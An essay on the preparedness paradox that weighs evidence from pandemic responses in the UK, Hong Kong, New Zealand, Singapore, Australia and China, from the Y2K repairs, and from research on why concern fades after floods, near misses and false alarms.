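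Some of the damage dated from before 2020. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 Report* that the country's emergency planning had failed its citizens. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* describes how planners had concentrated on influenza and had not considered how to run a test, trace and isolate strategy. Few people in government seem to have noticed the gap. An international index published in October 2019 had ranked the UK second in the world for preparedness, and the health department was assuring ministers that the country was ready. In her statement on the second report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett said that all four UK governments had relied in part on misleading assurances of this kind, and she too called February 2020 a lost month.

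Hallett also thinks that suspending flights from China in February would have given hospitals valuable extra time. This is less convincing than her criticism of testing. Genetic studies later traced most of the UK's early chains of infection to Spain, France and Italy, and very few to China, so suspending those flights alone would probably have gained little time. A wider border closure could have gained more, but the government was not making good use of the weeks it already had.

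The inquiry's best-known figure concerns restrictions rather than preparation. Hallett said that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks how UK public bodies use statistics, objected that her executive summary made this sound too certain. It also found that the modellers had assumed both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March began a week earlier, so the figure does not measure the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.

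The UK used the time that restrictions bought better in 2021 than in 2020. By the summer of 2020 it had much more testing capacity, but according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, none of its four governments had done much planning for a second wave, which scientists had predicted from early on. When the Delta variant appeared in spring 2021, the governments postponed the end of restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first, and they knew roughly how long that would take.

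### Hong Kong's oldest residents

Hong Kong had much longer to prepare. Between February 2020 and December 2021 it reported 12,649 cases and 213 deaths in a population of more than seven million. It kept these numbers low with strict quarantine for travellers, and by tracing and isolating every case it found. Sinovac's inactivated-virus vaccine became available there on 26 February 2021, and the mRNA vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech followed on 10 March, according to *Safety and Immunogenicity of a Booster Vaccination by CoronaVac or BNT162b2*. The city had about ten months to vaccinate people before the Omicron variant broke through its controls in January 2022.

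*COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022), by researchers from the American and Chinese disease control agencies and the University of Hong Kong, covers Hong Kong's outbreak from 6 January to 21 March 2022. In those eleven weeks, Hong Kong reported more than a million cases and 5,906 deaths, nearly 28 times as many deaths as in the previous two years. The daily death rate peaked on 14 March at 37.7 per million people.

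The table gives their figures for adults over 30. "Two doses" includes people who had also had a booster.

| Age | Two doses by 23 December 2021 | Deaths per million, unvaccinated | Deaths per million, two doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 | 80% | 1,039 | 17 |
| 60–69 | 63% | 2,784 | 108 |
| 70–79 | 45% | 5,841 | 396 |
| 80 and over | 18% | 17,250 | 2,696 |

Coverage was lowest among people over 80, who needed the vaccine most. Only 2 percent of them had received a booster. Unvaccinated people over 80 made up about 4 percent of the population in December but accounted for 51 percent of the deaths.

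Smith and colleagues calculate that unvaccinated people over 60 were 21 times as likely to die as those with two or more doses. This ratio is probably too high. They appear to have divided the deaths by the number of people still unvaccinated in March, which leaves out hundreds of thousands who had rushed to get a dose, many of them after being unvaccinated for much of the wave. Dividing by the December numbers gives a ratio of about six, which is too low because it counts those people as unvaccinated for the whole wave. The real figure lies somewhere between the two. The comparison also doesn't account for other illnesses. If the frailest people were the least likely to be vaccinated, their frailty would explain some of the difference in death rates.

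Even by the lower figure, vaccination would have prevented a large share of the deaths. *Lessons learned from the fifth wave of COVID-19 in Hong Kong* called the deaths of the unvaccinated elderly "an expected tragedy". But low coverage was not the only cause. Hospitals ran out of room in February and put patients on beds outdoors, and the virus spread quickly through crowded care homes. People over 80 who had two doses still died at a rate of 2,696 per million, more than three times the rate for the whole population.

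Even so, the delay helped Hong Kong. About 4.6 million people there had two vaccine doses before Omicron arrived, whereas hardly anyone would have had any protection if the virus had spread freely in 2020. By the middle of 2022, the city had reported less than half as many COVID-19 deaths per person as the UK. But it wasted time it could have used to protect its oldest residents.

### New Zealand, Singapore and Australia

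Smith and colleagues compare Hong Kong with New Zealand, which had also kept the virus out, so its people had little immunity from earlier infections. The two had similar surges of Omicron cases at about the same time, but 95 percent of New Zealanders over 60 had two vaccine doses, compared with 49 percent in Hong Kong. By the end of the study, New Zealand's daily deaths had peaked at 2.1 per million, about one-eighteenth of Hong Kong's rate. They rose somewhat higher in later waves that year but never came close to Hong Kong's peak.

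New Zealand did not use all of its time well. When the Delta variant reached Auckland in August 2021, only about a fifth of the country's people had received two vaccine doses. The government locked the city down for more than three months, set a 90 percent vaccination target, required teachers and health workers to be vaccinated, and held a televised "vaxathon" in October. Māori coverage lagged well behind the national average, and a tribunal ruled that the government had failed Māori by prioritising people mainly by age, since the Māori population is younger and becomes seriously ill earlier in life.

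Singapore prepared earlier. In April 2020 the government formed an expert group to pick out promising vaccines, and it paid for several before anyone knew which would work. The first Pfizer doses arrived in December 2020, and by the end of August 2021 about 80 percent of the population had two doses. Singapore also had trouble persuading some of its oldest residents to get vaccinated. The government let them come without appointments and sent teams to vaccinate people at home, and by the end of the year more than nine in ten people over 60 had two doses. It began to loosen restrictions while Delta was spreading, and deaths peaked that autumn at about three per million people a day.

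Australia had as much time as Singapore but bought its vaccines badly. In 2020 it relied mainly on AstraZeneca's vaccine, which a company in Melbourne would manufacture, and on one from the University of Queensland. It ordered only 10 million doses of Pfizer's, enough for about a fifth of the population. Australia abandoned the Queensland vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests. In April 2021, government advisers recommended that people under 50 have Pfizer's vaccine instead of AstraZeneca's, which in rare cases caused dangerous blood clots. At the end of June 2021, fewer than one in ten Australians had received two doses.

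It was reasonable in mid-2020 for Australia to bet on a vaccine it could make itself, but the government's lack of urgency over the following months is harder to defend. Ministers said that with so few infections the country could wait to see how the vaccines performed elsewhere, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, said in March 2021 that vaccination was "not a race". Sydney was locked down from June to October, and Melbourne had another long lockdown. Meanwhile, the government bought or swapped for spare doses from Poland, Singapore and the UK. Coverage passed 90 percent of people over 16 by the end of the year, just as Omicron began to spread widely, and it was even higher among the old. Daily deaths in 2022 peaked at roughly four per million, about a tenth of Hong Kong's peak. The slow start led to extra months of lockdown, and Australia was lucky that Omicron had not arrived in July.

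All three governments tied the end of restrictions to vaccination. Australia's plan allowed restrictions to ease once 70 percent and then 80 percent of adults had two doses, and Singapore's ministers announced in June 2021 that the country would have to live with the virus. Hong Kong's government spent 2021 trying to reopen its border with mainland China, which required it to keep cases at zero. Elderly people there had no date to prepare for, whereas those in Singapore and Sydney knew that the virus was coming.

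### Did low infection make the vaccine seem unnecessary?

Smith and colleagues say the reasons for low vaccination coverage among older people are unclear. They suggest that the success of Hong Kong's restrictions "might have resulted in further complacency", which would be a case of the preparedness paradox. They did not test this idea, and they cite only thin evidence for it, from a survey in mainland China. Older adults in that survey were more willing to accept a vaccine if they thought they were likely to catch the virus or if they trusted the government.

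The timing seems to support them. After ten months of vaccination, 18 percent of people over 80 had two doses. Three months later, with Omicron widespread, 39 percent did. The danger had suddenly become visible, but in the same weeks the government also introduced a vaccine pass for restaurants and other public places and sent more teams into care homes. *Outbreak control management* credits the pass with ending a long stall in vaccination. Because fear, the pass and the outreach arrived together, the jump in coverage doesn't show how much each contributed.

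*Outbreak control management* cites survey evidence that vaccine hesitancy increased as new waves of infection arrived. If complacency were the main cause, hesitancy should have fallen when infections rose. The researchers link hesitancy to doubts about the vaccines' safety, effectiveness and origin. In June 2021, more than half of respondents to another Hong Kong survey were hesitant about the vaccine or opposed to it.

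A vaccine shortage can't explain much. Both vaccines were free from the start, and adults could have a third dose from November 2021, according to *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves*. In May 2021 a member of the government's vaccine task force warned that unused Pfizer doses would soon expire.

Distrust of the government was widespread after the 2019 protests and the national security law that followed. This distrust probably lowered vaccination coverage overall, but it does not explain the differences between age groups. Young adults had been the most hostile to the government, yet 76 percent of people in their twenties had two doses. Many of them needed the vaccine for work or hoped to travel.

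Fear of side effects fits the age gap better. In the first weeks of the campaign, newspapers reported that several people with chronic illnesses had died soon after receiving the Sinovac vaccine. An expert committee found no evidence that the vaccine had killed them. But officials and doctors advised people with uncontrolled chronic conditions, possibly a large share of those over 80, to wait or ask a doctor first. Many doctors were cautious, and some families decided that an elderly parent who rarely left home was safer without the vaccine.

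These explanations work together. A frail man in Hong Kong who heard in the summer of 2021 that the vaccine might harm him would weigh that against his chance of catching COVID-19, which was close to zero. He was right about the risk that month, but he and his doctor wrongly assumed that the border controls would hold until he was ready to be vaccinated. Low infection probably mattered mostly because it gave people little reason to overcome a fear they already had.

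New Zealand and Singapore are evidence that a place can keep infections low and still vaccinate nearly all its old people, but they do not rule out complacency in Hong Kong. New Zealand and Australia did most of their vaccinating during Delta outbreaks, and Singapore also had Delta clusters in the summer of 2021. Of the four, only Hong Kong had almost no local infections in the second half of that year. Delta may have helped the other three vaccinate people by frightening them while the virus was still fairly contained.

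Four places are too few to separate these causes properly. They differed in the age of their populations, how crowded their homes were, which vaccines people received and how much people trusted officials. Hong Kong has an especially old population, and many of its oldest residents chose Sinovac, which protected less well than Pfizer's vaccine after two doses. The comparison is good evidence that Hong Kong could have vaccinated far more of its old people in the time it had, but we can learn little from it about how many of them stayed unvaccinated because they felt safe.

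### Mainland China's reopening

China's government had the longest delay, and it could watch what happened in Hong Kong. It dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December 2022, after months of lockdowns and a wave of street protests. The virus infected most of the population within weeks.

Nobody knows how many people died. China's officials at first counted only people who died of respiratory failure and reported almost no deaths. They later announced about 60,000 hospital deaths between 8 December and 12 January, and by early February the total, which left out everyone who died at home, had passed 80,000. To help plan for the next wave, *Prediction of the next major outbreak of COVID-19 in Mainland China* used Hong Kong's records as well as the data that China's disease control agency had released.

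In a 2023 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Hong Xiao and colleagues independently estimated how far deaths had risen above normal, using obituaries from three Chinese universities. They then used internet searches for terms such as "funeral parlour" to extend the result to the rest of the country. They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in December and January, with a range from 710,000 to 4.4 million. Even this wide range may understate the uncertainty, because university staff are not typical of China and people may search for funeral parlours out of worry or because they have read the news.

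China's official count comes to fewer than 60 deaths per million people, and the central estimate to about 1,300. Hong Kong had reported about 800 per million by 21 March 2022. The official figure is very hard to believe, because it would mean that China came through its first great wave far better than Hong Kong despite a similar lack of earlier infection and many old people still without a booster. It is impossible to tell whether China did somewhat better or somewhat worse than Hong Kong.

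It is easier to judge how China used its time, because the government published vaccine coverage. Officials first offered the vaccines only to people aged 18 to 59, because the early trials included few older people, and many older people took the age limit as a sign that the vaccines were dangerous for them. In March 2022, while Hong Kong's hospitals were full, 51 percent of mainland Chinese over 80 had completed their first course and 20 percent had received a booster. By late November, eight months later, the figures were 66 and 40 percent. The government could make whole cities queue for tests every few days, yet it raised first-course coverage in this age group by 15 percentage points in those eight months, while Hong Kong had managed 21 points in three months, in the middle of its outbreak. On 29 November China's health authorities announced a drive to vaccinate people over 80 by the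 end of January, and the restrictions ended eight days later.

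## Did Y2K repairs prevent a disaster, and how could anyone tell?

The deaths of so many unvaccinated people in Hong Kong showed that it had wasted time. The repairs for the Y2K bug, a fault in the way computers stored dates, are harder to judge. Engineers knew years ahead when most of the harm was due, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent it. So little went wrong on 1 January 2000 that people still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger had been small all along.

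### Two missing digits

Computer storage was scarce and expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by recording only the last two digits of a year. They did not expect anyone to be using their programs in 2000. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about the problem in 1971, as the historian Zachary Loeb recounted in Newsday, but most organisations left it alone until the 1990s.

A program that stores 2000 as "00" treats it as earlier than 1999. Suppose a customer put $1,000 in a bank in January 1995 at 5 percent simple interest. In January 2000 the program should subtract 1995 from 2000, get five years and add $250. With two-digit years, it subtracts 95 from 0 and gets minus 95 years. It then calculates interest of minus $4,750, and the customer appears to owe the bank $3,750.

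Sorting and expiry checks go wrong for the same reason. In a list sorted by date, a payment made on 1 January 2000 comes before everything from the 1990s, so a program that looks for the latest payments at the end of the list misses it. A credit card valid until 2000 looks as if it expired in 1900.

Some of these errors appeared long before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) mentions a 104-year-old American woman who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because she had been born in "88". Martyn Thomas is a software engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work in the 1990s.

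The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept the stored dates and changed how the program read them. In The Conversation's example, the program reads 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s. Windowing was a temporary repair because it fails once dates pass the end of the window.

Embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts, pumps and power stations, were a separate worry. In the mid-1990s nobody knew how many of them kept track of the date, or what they would do if they got it wrong.

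### What the repairs cost and what still failed

Nobody knows how much the world spent on Y2K. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected several estimates. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's preparations, gave another in the Office of International Information Programs interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000).

| Estimate by | United States | World |
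|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | $100 billion | – |
| John Koskinen | – | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner Group | $150–225 billion | – |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |

Koskinen got his figure by roughly doubling the Commerce Department's, because he thought Americans had done about half of the world's spending. Other estimates came from multiplying the number of lines of code by a price, often a dollar a line. It is also hard to say how much of the money was spent on Y2K alone. Many companies replaced computers they would have replaced within two or three years anyway, so part of the cost was ordinary spending that came early.

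The Senate committee listed failures in dozens of countries, though it could not confirm each one or be sure Y2K had caused it. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A boiler pump failed in the far east of Russia and 8,900 people lost their heating. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes more serious faults in US government systems. The ground station for a military intelligence satellite system broke down and did not fully recover until 3 January. Equipment that warns of dangerous changes in wind stopped working at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in bad weather.

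In one of the worst known Y2K failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield, in northern England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000 until staff found the fault in May. As a result, 154 women received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four women gave birth to babies with the condition after the hospital had told them their risk was low.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

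The Australian economist John Quiggin questioned the scare in newspaper columns before 1 January 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired their few critical systems thoroughly and repaired the rest only if they broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

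Much of his case rests on places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians tried to repair only critical systems. A British organisation, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Italy had only scattered problems, such as faults in courthouse computers. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs, including many in English-speaking countries, also reported few problems.

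Quiggin argues that people could have predicted during 1999 that critical systems would not fail in 2000. Many organisations started their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their programs already had to handle the new dates. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of all Y2K failures would occur that year, which implied that about twice as many would follow. Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was no critical failures, because he found no reports of any in 1999. But many organisations had already repaired their accounting systems by then, and companies had little reason to publicise their failures.

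He also points out that officials ended Y2K programmes within months, although some had been due to run for years. The president's Y2K council closed at the end of March 2000, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). These closures are weak evidence that there had been no danger, because the main date had passed and computer departments could handle any remaining faults themselves. The Senate committee's charter had also always required it to disband at the end of February.

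A more serious complaint is that the repairs were never properly evaluated. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, yet the government's official account of the programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits. In Washington, a House subcommittee held a final hearing in January 2000 and concluded that federal agencies had not wasted their money. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported the reasoning of its chairman, Stephen Horn, that companies with shareholders would never have squandered hundreds of millions of dollars on unnecessary repairs. It also reported that the panel did not know whether some of the money had been wasted and probably would not investigate.

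Horn's argument works only if companies had good reason to avoid overspending, and Quiggin explains why they may not have. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings but a lot of blame, and possibly a lawsuit, if anything broke, while one who repaired everything could always say that the repairs had worked. Koskinen made much the same point while defending the spending, saying that the head of a company whose systems failed could not have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

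Thomas believes the danger was real but also describes waste. Auditors had told companies to get assurances about their equipment, and some suppliers used this to force customers into unnecessary upgrades. Some suppliers refused to certify machines they knew had never contained a clock.

### Why those who did little may have escaped

Many organisations that did little still benefited from other people's work. Software companies sent out fixes, often for free, so a small firm could receive a repaired program in an ordinary update. Multinational companies repaired their systems in countries whose governments had hardly started. In many places workers switched to manual operation or stood by overnight to deal with faults. Some organisations turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

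Late starters could also do the work more cheaply. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), sponsored by the United Nations and funded by the World Bank, reported that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line in 1996, but that the price later fell to a few cents as automatic tools improved. Early testing also showed which checks were unnecessary. According to Koskinen, it took about a year of testing to establish that lifts would be fine, and after that nobody else had to check them.

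Quiggin replies that Australia could then have copied Italy and waited. Waiting might have worked for a small office, but it would have been risky for a large bank or government department with millions of lines of code. US agencies began coordinated repairs in 1995 and were still working on them in mid-1999. Only 21 percent of the critical systems in the main federal departments were ready in May 1997, and the share did not reach 99.9 percent until December 1999. The late starters also depended on tools and test results that would not have existed if everyone had waited.

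Another common reply is that poorer countries had fewer computers to go wrong. Koskinen said many of their power and telephone systems used analogue controls, which were not at risk. This explanation is plausible for much of the developing world, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere.

Low Y2K spending in some countries is hard to explain by a lack of computers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's spending index, which adjusted for how many automated systems each country had, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Later starts, lower wages and simpler systems may explain some of the remaining gap, but overspending by some rich countries would also produce such a gap.

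Finally, many organisations repaired failures without telling anyone. In surveys before the date change, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had heard about almost none of them. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. The number of known failures is therefore too low, perhaps by a lot. But if companies could repair so many faults before customers noticed, this supports Quiggin's view that fixing things after they broke was often good enough.

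### Telling prevention from a false alarm

A quiet New Year was likely whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small, so it is very weak evidence about which was true. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the danger was equally likely to be grave or slight. Suppose also that the chance of a quiet New Year was 99 percent if the danger was slight, and 90 percent if it was grave but engineers had repaired the important systems. After a quiet New Year, that person should lower their probability that the danger was grave from 50 percent to about 48. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever people expect the repairs to work.

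To tell whether the repairs prevented a disaster, we need to know what happened to systems that nobody had repaired. Successful prevention often makes it impossible to see what would have happened without it, though the H1N1 vaccine came so late in most countries that people could see how mild the virus was without it. Y2K was unusually easy to study because engineers could set an unrepaired machine's clock forward and watch what it did.

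In 1997, for example, the carmaker Chrysler tested one of its assembly plants by setting the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have worked out people's pay. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of its computer systems would have stopped without repairs, including those that paid staff and benefits. Koskinen had good reason to defend the work, and he did not explain how the county had reached that figure.

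Other tests found far fewer problems. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 of them used dates. Only about three of those, or 4 percent, had a problem with the year 2000. Kraft considered even these important, because it would have had to shut down a production line if it could not be sure the food was cooked properly.

Fears about embedded chips turned out to be greatly exaggerated across all industries. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of the chips would fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The International Y2K Cooperation Center added that a failure often meant only that the equipment displayed wrong information while the service carried on. The tests therefore support fears about payroll and finance much more than fears about power cuts.

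In 1996, a date error shut down the whole control system at an aluminium smelter and damaged the plant. The software worked out the date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366, and on the last day of that leap year it got zero, which it could not handle. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which used the same software, heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control. The fault came from the leap year, not from two-digit years. The case supports both sides of the debate over Y2K repairs, since the first plant suffered an expensive failure and the second avoided one with a few hours' warning and no repairs.

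Another useful comparison is between customers who installed free updates and customers of the same products who ignored them. Some shops that had not updated their CyberCash payment software charged shoppers' cards twice. By mid-February 2000, the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, had counted at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Officials traced most of them to hospitals and doctors who had not upgraded their systems. So the fault was real, and the updates prevented it. But the harm to these customers was mostly inconvenience, as Quiggin would expect.

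Comparing countries is less informative, because nobody measured well how much repair work each had done. In early 1999 the Senate committee predicted that the most serious problems would occur abroad, as Internet Scout summarised at the time. They did not, and the committee later admitted that it was somewhat surprised. The failed forecast is evidence against the more frightening accounts of Y2K, but weaker evidence if foreign engineers did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, as the committee came to believe. Italy is evidence that a country could repair its critical systems late and leave most of the rest alone, but it does not show what would have happened if Italians had repaired nothing.

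In Freakonomics' *Was the Y2K threat real, imagined, or invented?*, the economist Steven Levitt asked whether any test had ever shown that a system would have failed catastrophically. Testing did find that a plant would have locked its workers in, if that counts as catastrophic. Koskinen went much further, saying that if everyone had stopped work two years before the date, "the world as we knew it would end", because stock exchanges and banks could not have operated. His claim is reasonably convincing for large financial companies, whose programs constantly calculated with dates and whose errors could have spread to other companies, but much less so for electricity and telephones.

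The repairs probably prevented serious disruption to banking, pay and government benefits, perhaps lasting days or weeks. A former Y2K worker who commented on Quiggin's blog post *Y2K* found no faults himself but suspected that, without the repairs, Australia's welfare payments would have failed and taken hours or days to restore. This is only one person's recollection, but the failure he describes is plausible, and a government would spend a lot to avoid it.

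Quiggin is probably right that many organisations checked far more equipment than they needed to, but how much they could have saved is less clear. Nobody could know that lifts and most chips were safe until someone had tested them, so a test that found nothing was not necessarily a waste. By early 1999, when Quiggin thinks the evidence was good enough to change course, the largest organisations had already done much of their work. Waiting for a failure is safe only if someone will notice it quickly, and nobody noticed the one in Sheffield for nearly five months.

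Governments could have settled much of this question cheaply by keeping unrepaired copies of a random sample of programs, running them on spare computers with the date set to 2000, and recording what broke and how long it took to fix. The results would have shown which repairs were worth the money.

### Did the quiet outcome make people less willing to prepare?

If people concluded from Y2K that experts exaggerate, successful repairs may have weakened later preparations. This would be an example of the preparedness paradox, at least where the danger was real. The Conversation claims that climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination often cite Y2K as proof that experts can't be trusted, but gives no figures or examples. Loeb writes that most people who remember Y2K think of it as a joke. Because he was working on a history of the subject, his impression is some evidence of public opinion,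 but it does not show that anyone prepared less for a later danger.

At first, officials hoped for the opposite effect. The Senate committee said that company directors now took computer failures more seriously and that the contacts made during the repairs would help protect power, banking and telephone networks from attack. It also warned that breaking up Y2K teams so quickly risked scattering what they had learned. GAO urged the government not to lose momentum. At Horn's final hearing, the State Department's chief information officer said that federal agencies did not have the money for protection against such attacks. He spoke less than four weeks after the date change, so the shortage probably had other causes.

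Some people later treated Y2K as an example to follow. In March 2020, Koskinen (2020) offered officials facing COVID-19 the lessons he had drawn from it.

Nobody seems to have measured how Y2K affected later decisions. A good study would compare people's trust in warnings before and after January 1, 2000, or check whether companies that thought they had overspent on Y2K then spent less on other kinds of protection. Without such a study, the claim that Y2K made people complacent is a plausible guess. Experiments on near misses and false alarms are a better guide to how people react when a predicted harm does not happen.

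## Why does concern fade when nothing happens?

Researchers have measured how concern rises and falls around floods, hurricanes and tornado warnings. Most of this work comes from the United States, where the government keeps detailed records of who buys flood insurance and how each county votes. The research suggests that concern fades partly because people forget and partly for reasons that have little to do with memory.

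### Forgetting floods

Ordinary home insurance in the United States does not cover floods. Owners who want cover buy a separate policy through the federal government's National Flood Insurance Program and decide each year whether to renew it. The programme does not raise an owner's premium after a flood, so if purchases jump that year, people have probably become more worried.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases around floods that led the president to declare a disaster between 1990 and 2007. For each year before and after a flood, he estimated how much the number of policies per resident differed from its level in the year before the flood. He controlled for permanent differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, so in effect he compared communities that flooded with communities in the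 same state that did not. The comparison is fair as long as chance determines which year a community floods.

Flood insurance purchases showed no trend before a flood. They rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood, reached 9 percent above the starting level a year later, and then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish them from the level before the flood.

People who remembered every flood would behave differently. Suppose two towns have each had five floods in 50 years, and this year only one of them floods. A resident who counts floods would now put the yearly chance at 6 in 51 (11.8 percent) in the flooded town and 5 in 51 (9.8 percent) in the other. If neither town floods for the next nine years, the estimates fall to 10 and 8.3 percent. Both residents are less worried, but most of the gap between their estimates remains, whereas in the real data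 the gap closed. Gallagher tested this more formally by simulating residents who knew about every declared flood since 1958, and their estimates did not follow the pattern of actual purchases.

Television also affected purchases. Communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded area increased their purchases by about a third as much as the flooded communities did, and the effect lasted six years. Within a television market, the increase did not depend on distance from the flood or on whether the flooded town had a similar history of flooding, although residents should learn more about their own risk from a flood in a similar town. People seem to have responded more because the flood drew their attention to the danger than because they had carefully reassessed their risk.

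Another explanation for the decline is that the people who remember the flood move away. Gallagher found that purchases fell back quickly in growing communities but stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers had not heard about the flood. But when he compared counties by how many people moved in each year, he found no significant difference, so the evidence is mixed.

The other is a federal rule that makes many recipients of disaster aid buy flood insurance. In a 2017 study of purchases after hurricanes, the economist Carolyn Kousky attributed much of the increase to this rule. If she is right, part of the later decline comes from people dropping policies they never wanted. But the rule can't explain why purchases also rose in towns that didn't flood and had only seen the flood on television, so some of the rise and decline is probably still due to fear that wore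 off.

### How soon households drop their policies

Gallagher had data only on the total number of policies in each community. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) tracked individual policies from 2001 to 2009. Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73 percent were still in force after one year, 49 percent after two and 20 percent after eight. Owners whose policies began in later years typically kept them for two to four years.

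Some of these owners had moved, which ends the policy, but moving leaves many of the lapses unexplained. Of the 2001 policies, 27 percent lapsed in their first year, while fewer than one in six Americans in national surveys said they had lived somewhere else a year earlier. The typical American had lived in the same home for five or six years.

Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in 2005, and the number of flood insurance policies nationwide grew by 14 percent the following year, compared with no more than 4 percent in the other years. People who bought in 2006 dropped their policies a little sooner than those who bought just before them. After three years, 48 percent still had their policies, compared with 53 percent of 2005 buyers and 57 percent of 2003 buyers. The difference is small, and the 2006 buyers kept their policies longer than the 2001 buyers did, so demand after Katrina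 did not fade much faster than usual.

Michel-Kerjan and colleagues were surprised to find that owners in high-risk areas dropped their flood insurance about as quickly as everyone else. Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* is more reassuring. Among policies more than ten years old, roughly 72 percent were in areas with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, compared with half of the policies that began in 2012. The two results are not directly comparable, because the second covers only policies still in force at one point in time, and the mix of buyers may have changed over the years. Mortgage lenders must require insurance in these areas, so owners may keep a policy without being especially worried.

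Surveys in New Orleans suggest that concern can fade quickly even after a catastrophe. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 percent of voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The real decline was probably smaller, because the first figure counted people's top two priorities and the second counted only one. Engineers had also repaired many of the levees by then, so some residents had good reason to worry more about other problems.

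### Lucky escapes

Forgetting takes time, but a near miss can make people feel safer immediately. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft to stay on schedule. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in one version the mission succeeded, in another a fault appeared and luck saved the spacecraft, and in a third the same fault ruined the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and both clearly better than the one whose mission failed.

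In further experiments, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than those who did not. They seemed to feel safer even though they believed the odds of failure were roughly the same, so telling people the correct probability may not be enough to make them careful.

In a 2011 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Dillon, Tinsley and their colleague Matthew Cronin asked people to imagine living in a house at risk from a hurricane. Those who read that earlier storms had spared the house by luck were less willing to buy flood insurance. They were also less willing to evacuate, even when the researchers told them the probability of damage. Members of the public and people with a professional interest in disasters responded similarly.

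Whether concern fades after a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), participants who learned only that they had come through unharmed took fewer precautions the next time, while those who also learned how close the harm had come took more. This pattern appeared in decisions about household evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deepwater oil drilling.

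Feeling safer after escaping harm is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 10 percent chance of damage in each storm, or weak, with a 50 percent chance. The chance of damage in the next storm is then 30 percent. If the house comes through three storms unharmed, it is probably sturdy, and the chance falls to about 16 percent, so its owner has good reason to worry less. But when researchers tell people the probability of damage, earlier luck adds no information, and people who relax anyway are making an error.

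Real escapes usually fall between these cases, because nobody knows the odds and people cannot easily tell whether luck or strong defenses protected them. After SARS, for example, a health minister could reasonably have become more confident in contact tracing, but not in its ability to stop a more contagious virus.

These experiments are good evidence that framing affects what people say they would do in an imagined situation, but weaker evidence about real homeowners, who would have to pay for the insurance and could ask their neighbours what happened in the last storm. People may also eventually stop believing an official who describes every escape as almost a disaster.

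### Do false alarms stop people from listening?

A false alarm is a warning of harm that doesn't come. After many false alarms, people may stop responding, as the villagers do in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Before 2009, researchers had found little evidence of this. In 1998, for example, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter reported on South Carolina residents who had faced evacuation orders for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead, but the first false alarm did little to make people ignore the second order.

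The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found a much stronger effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). The false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed, varies across the United States. They compared tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different ratios, allowing for other differences such as the strength of each storm. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more.

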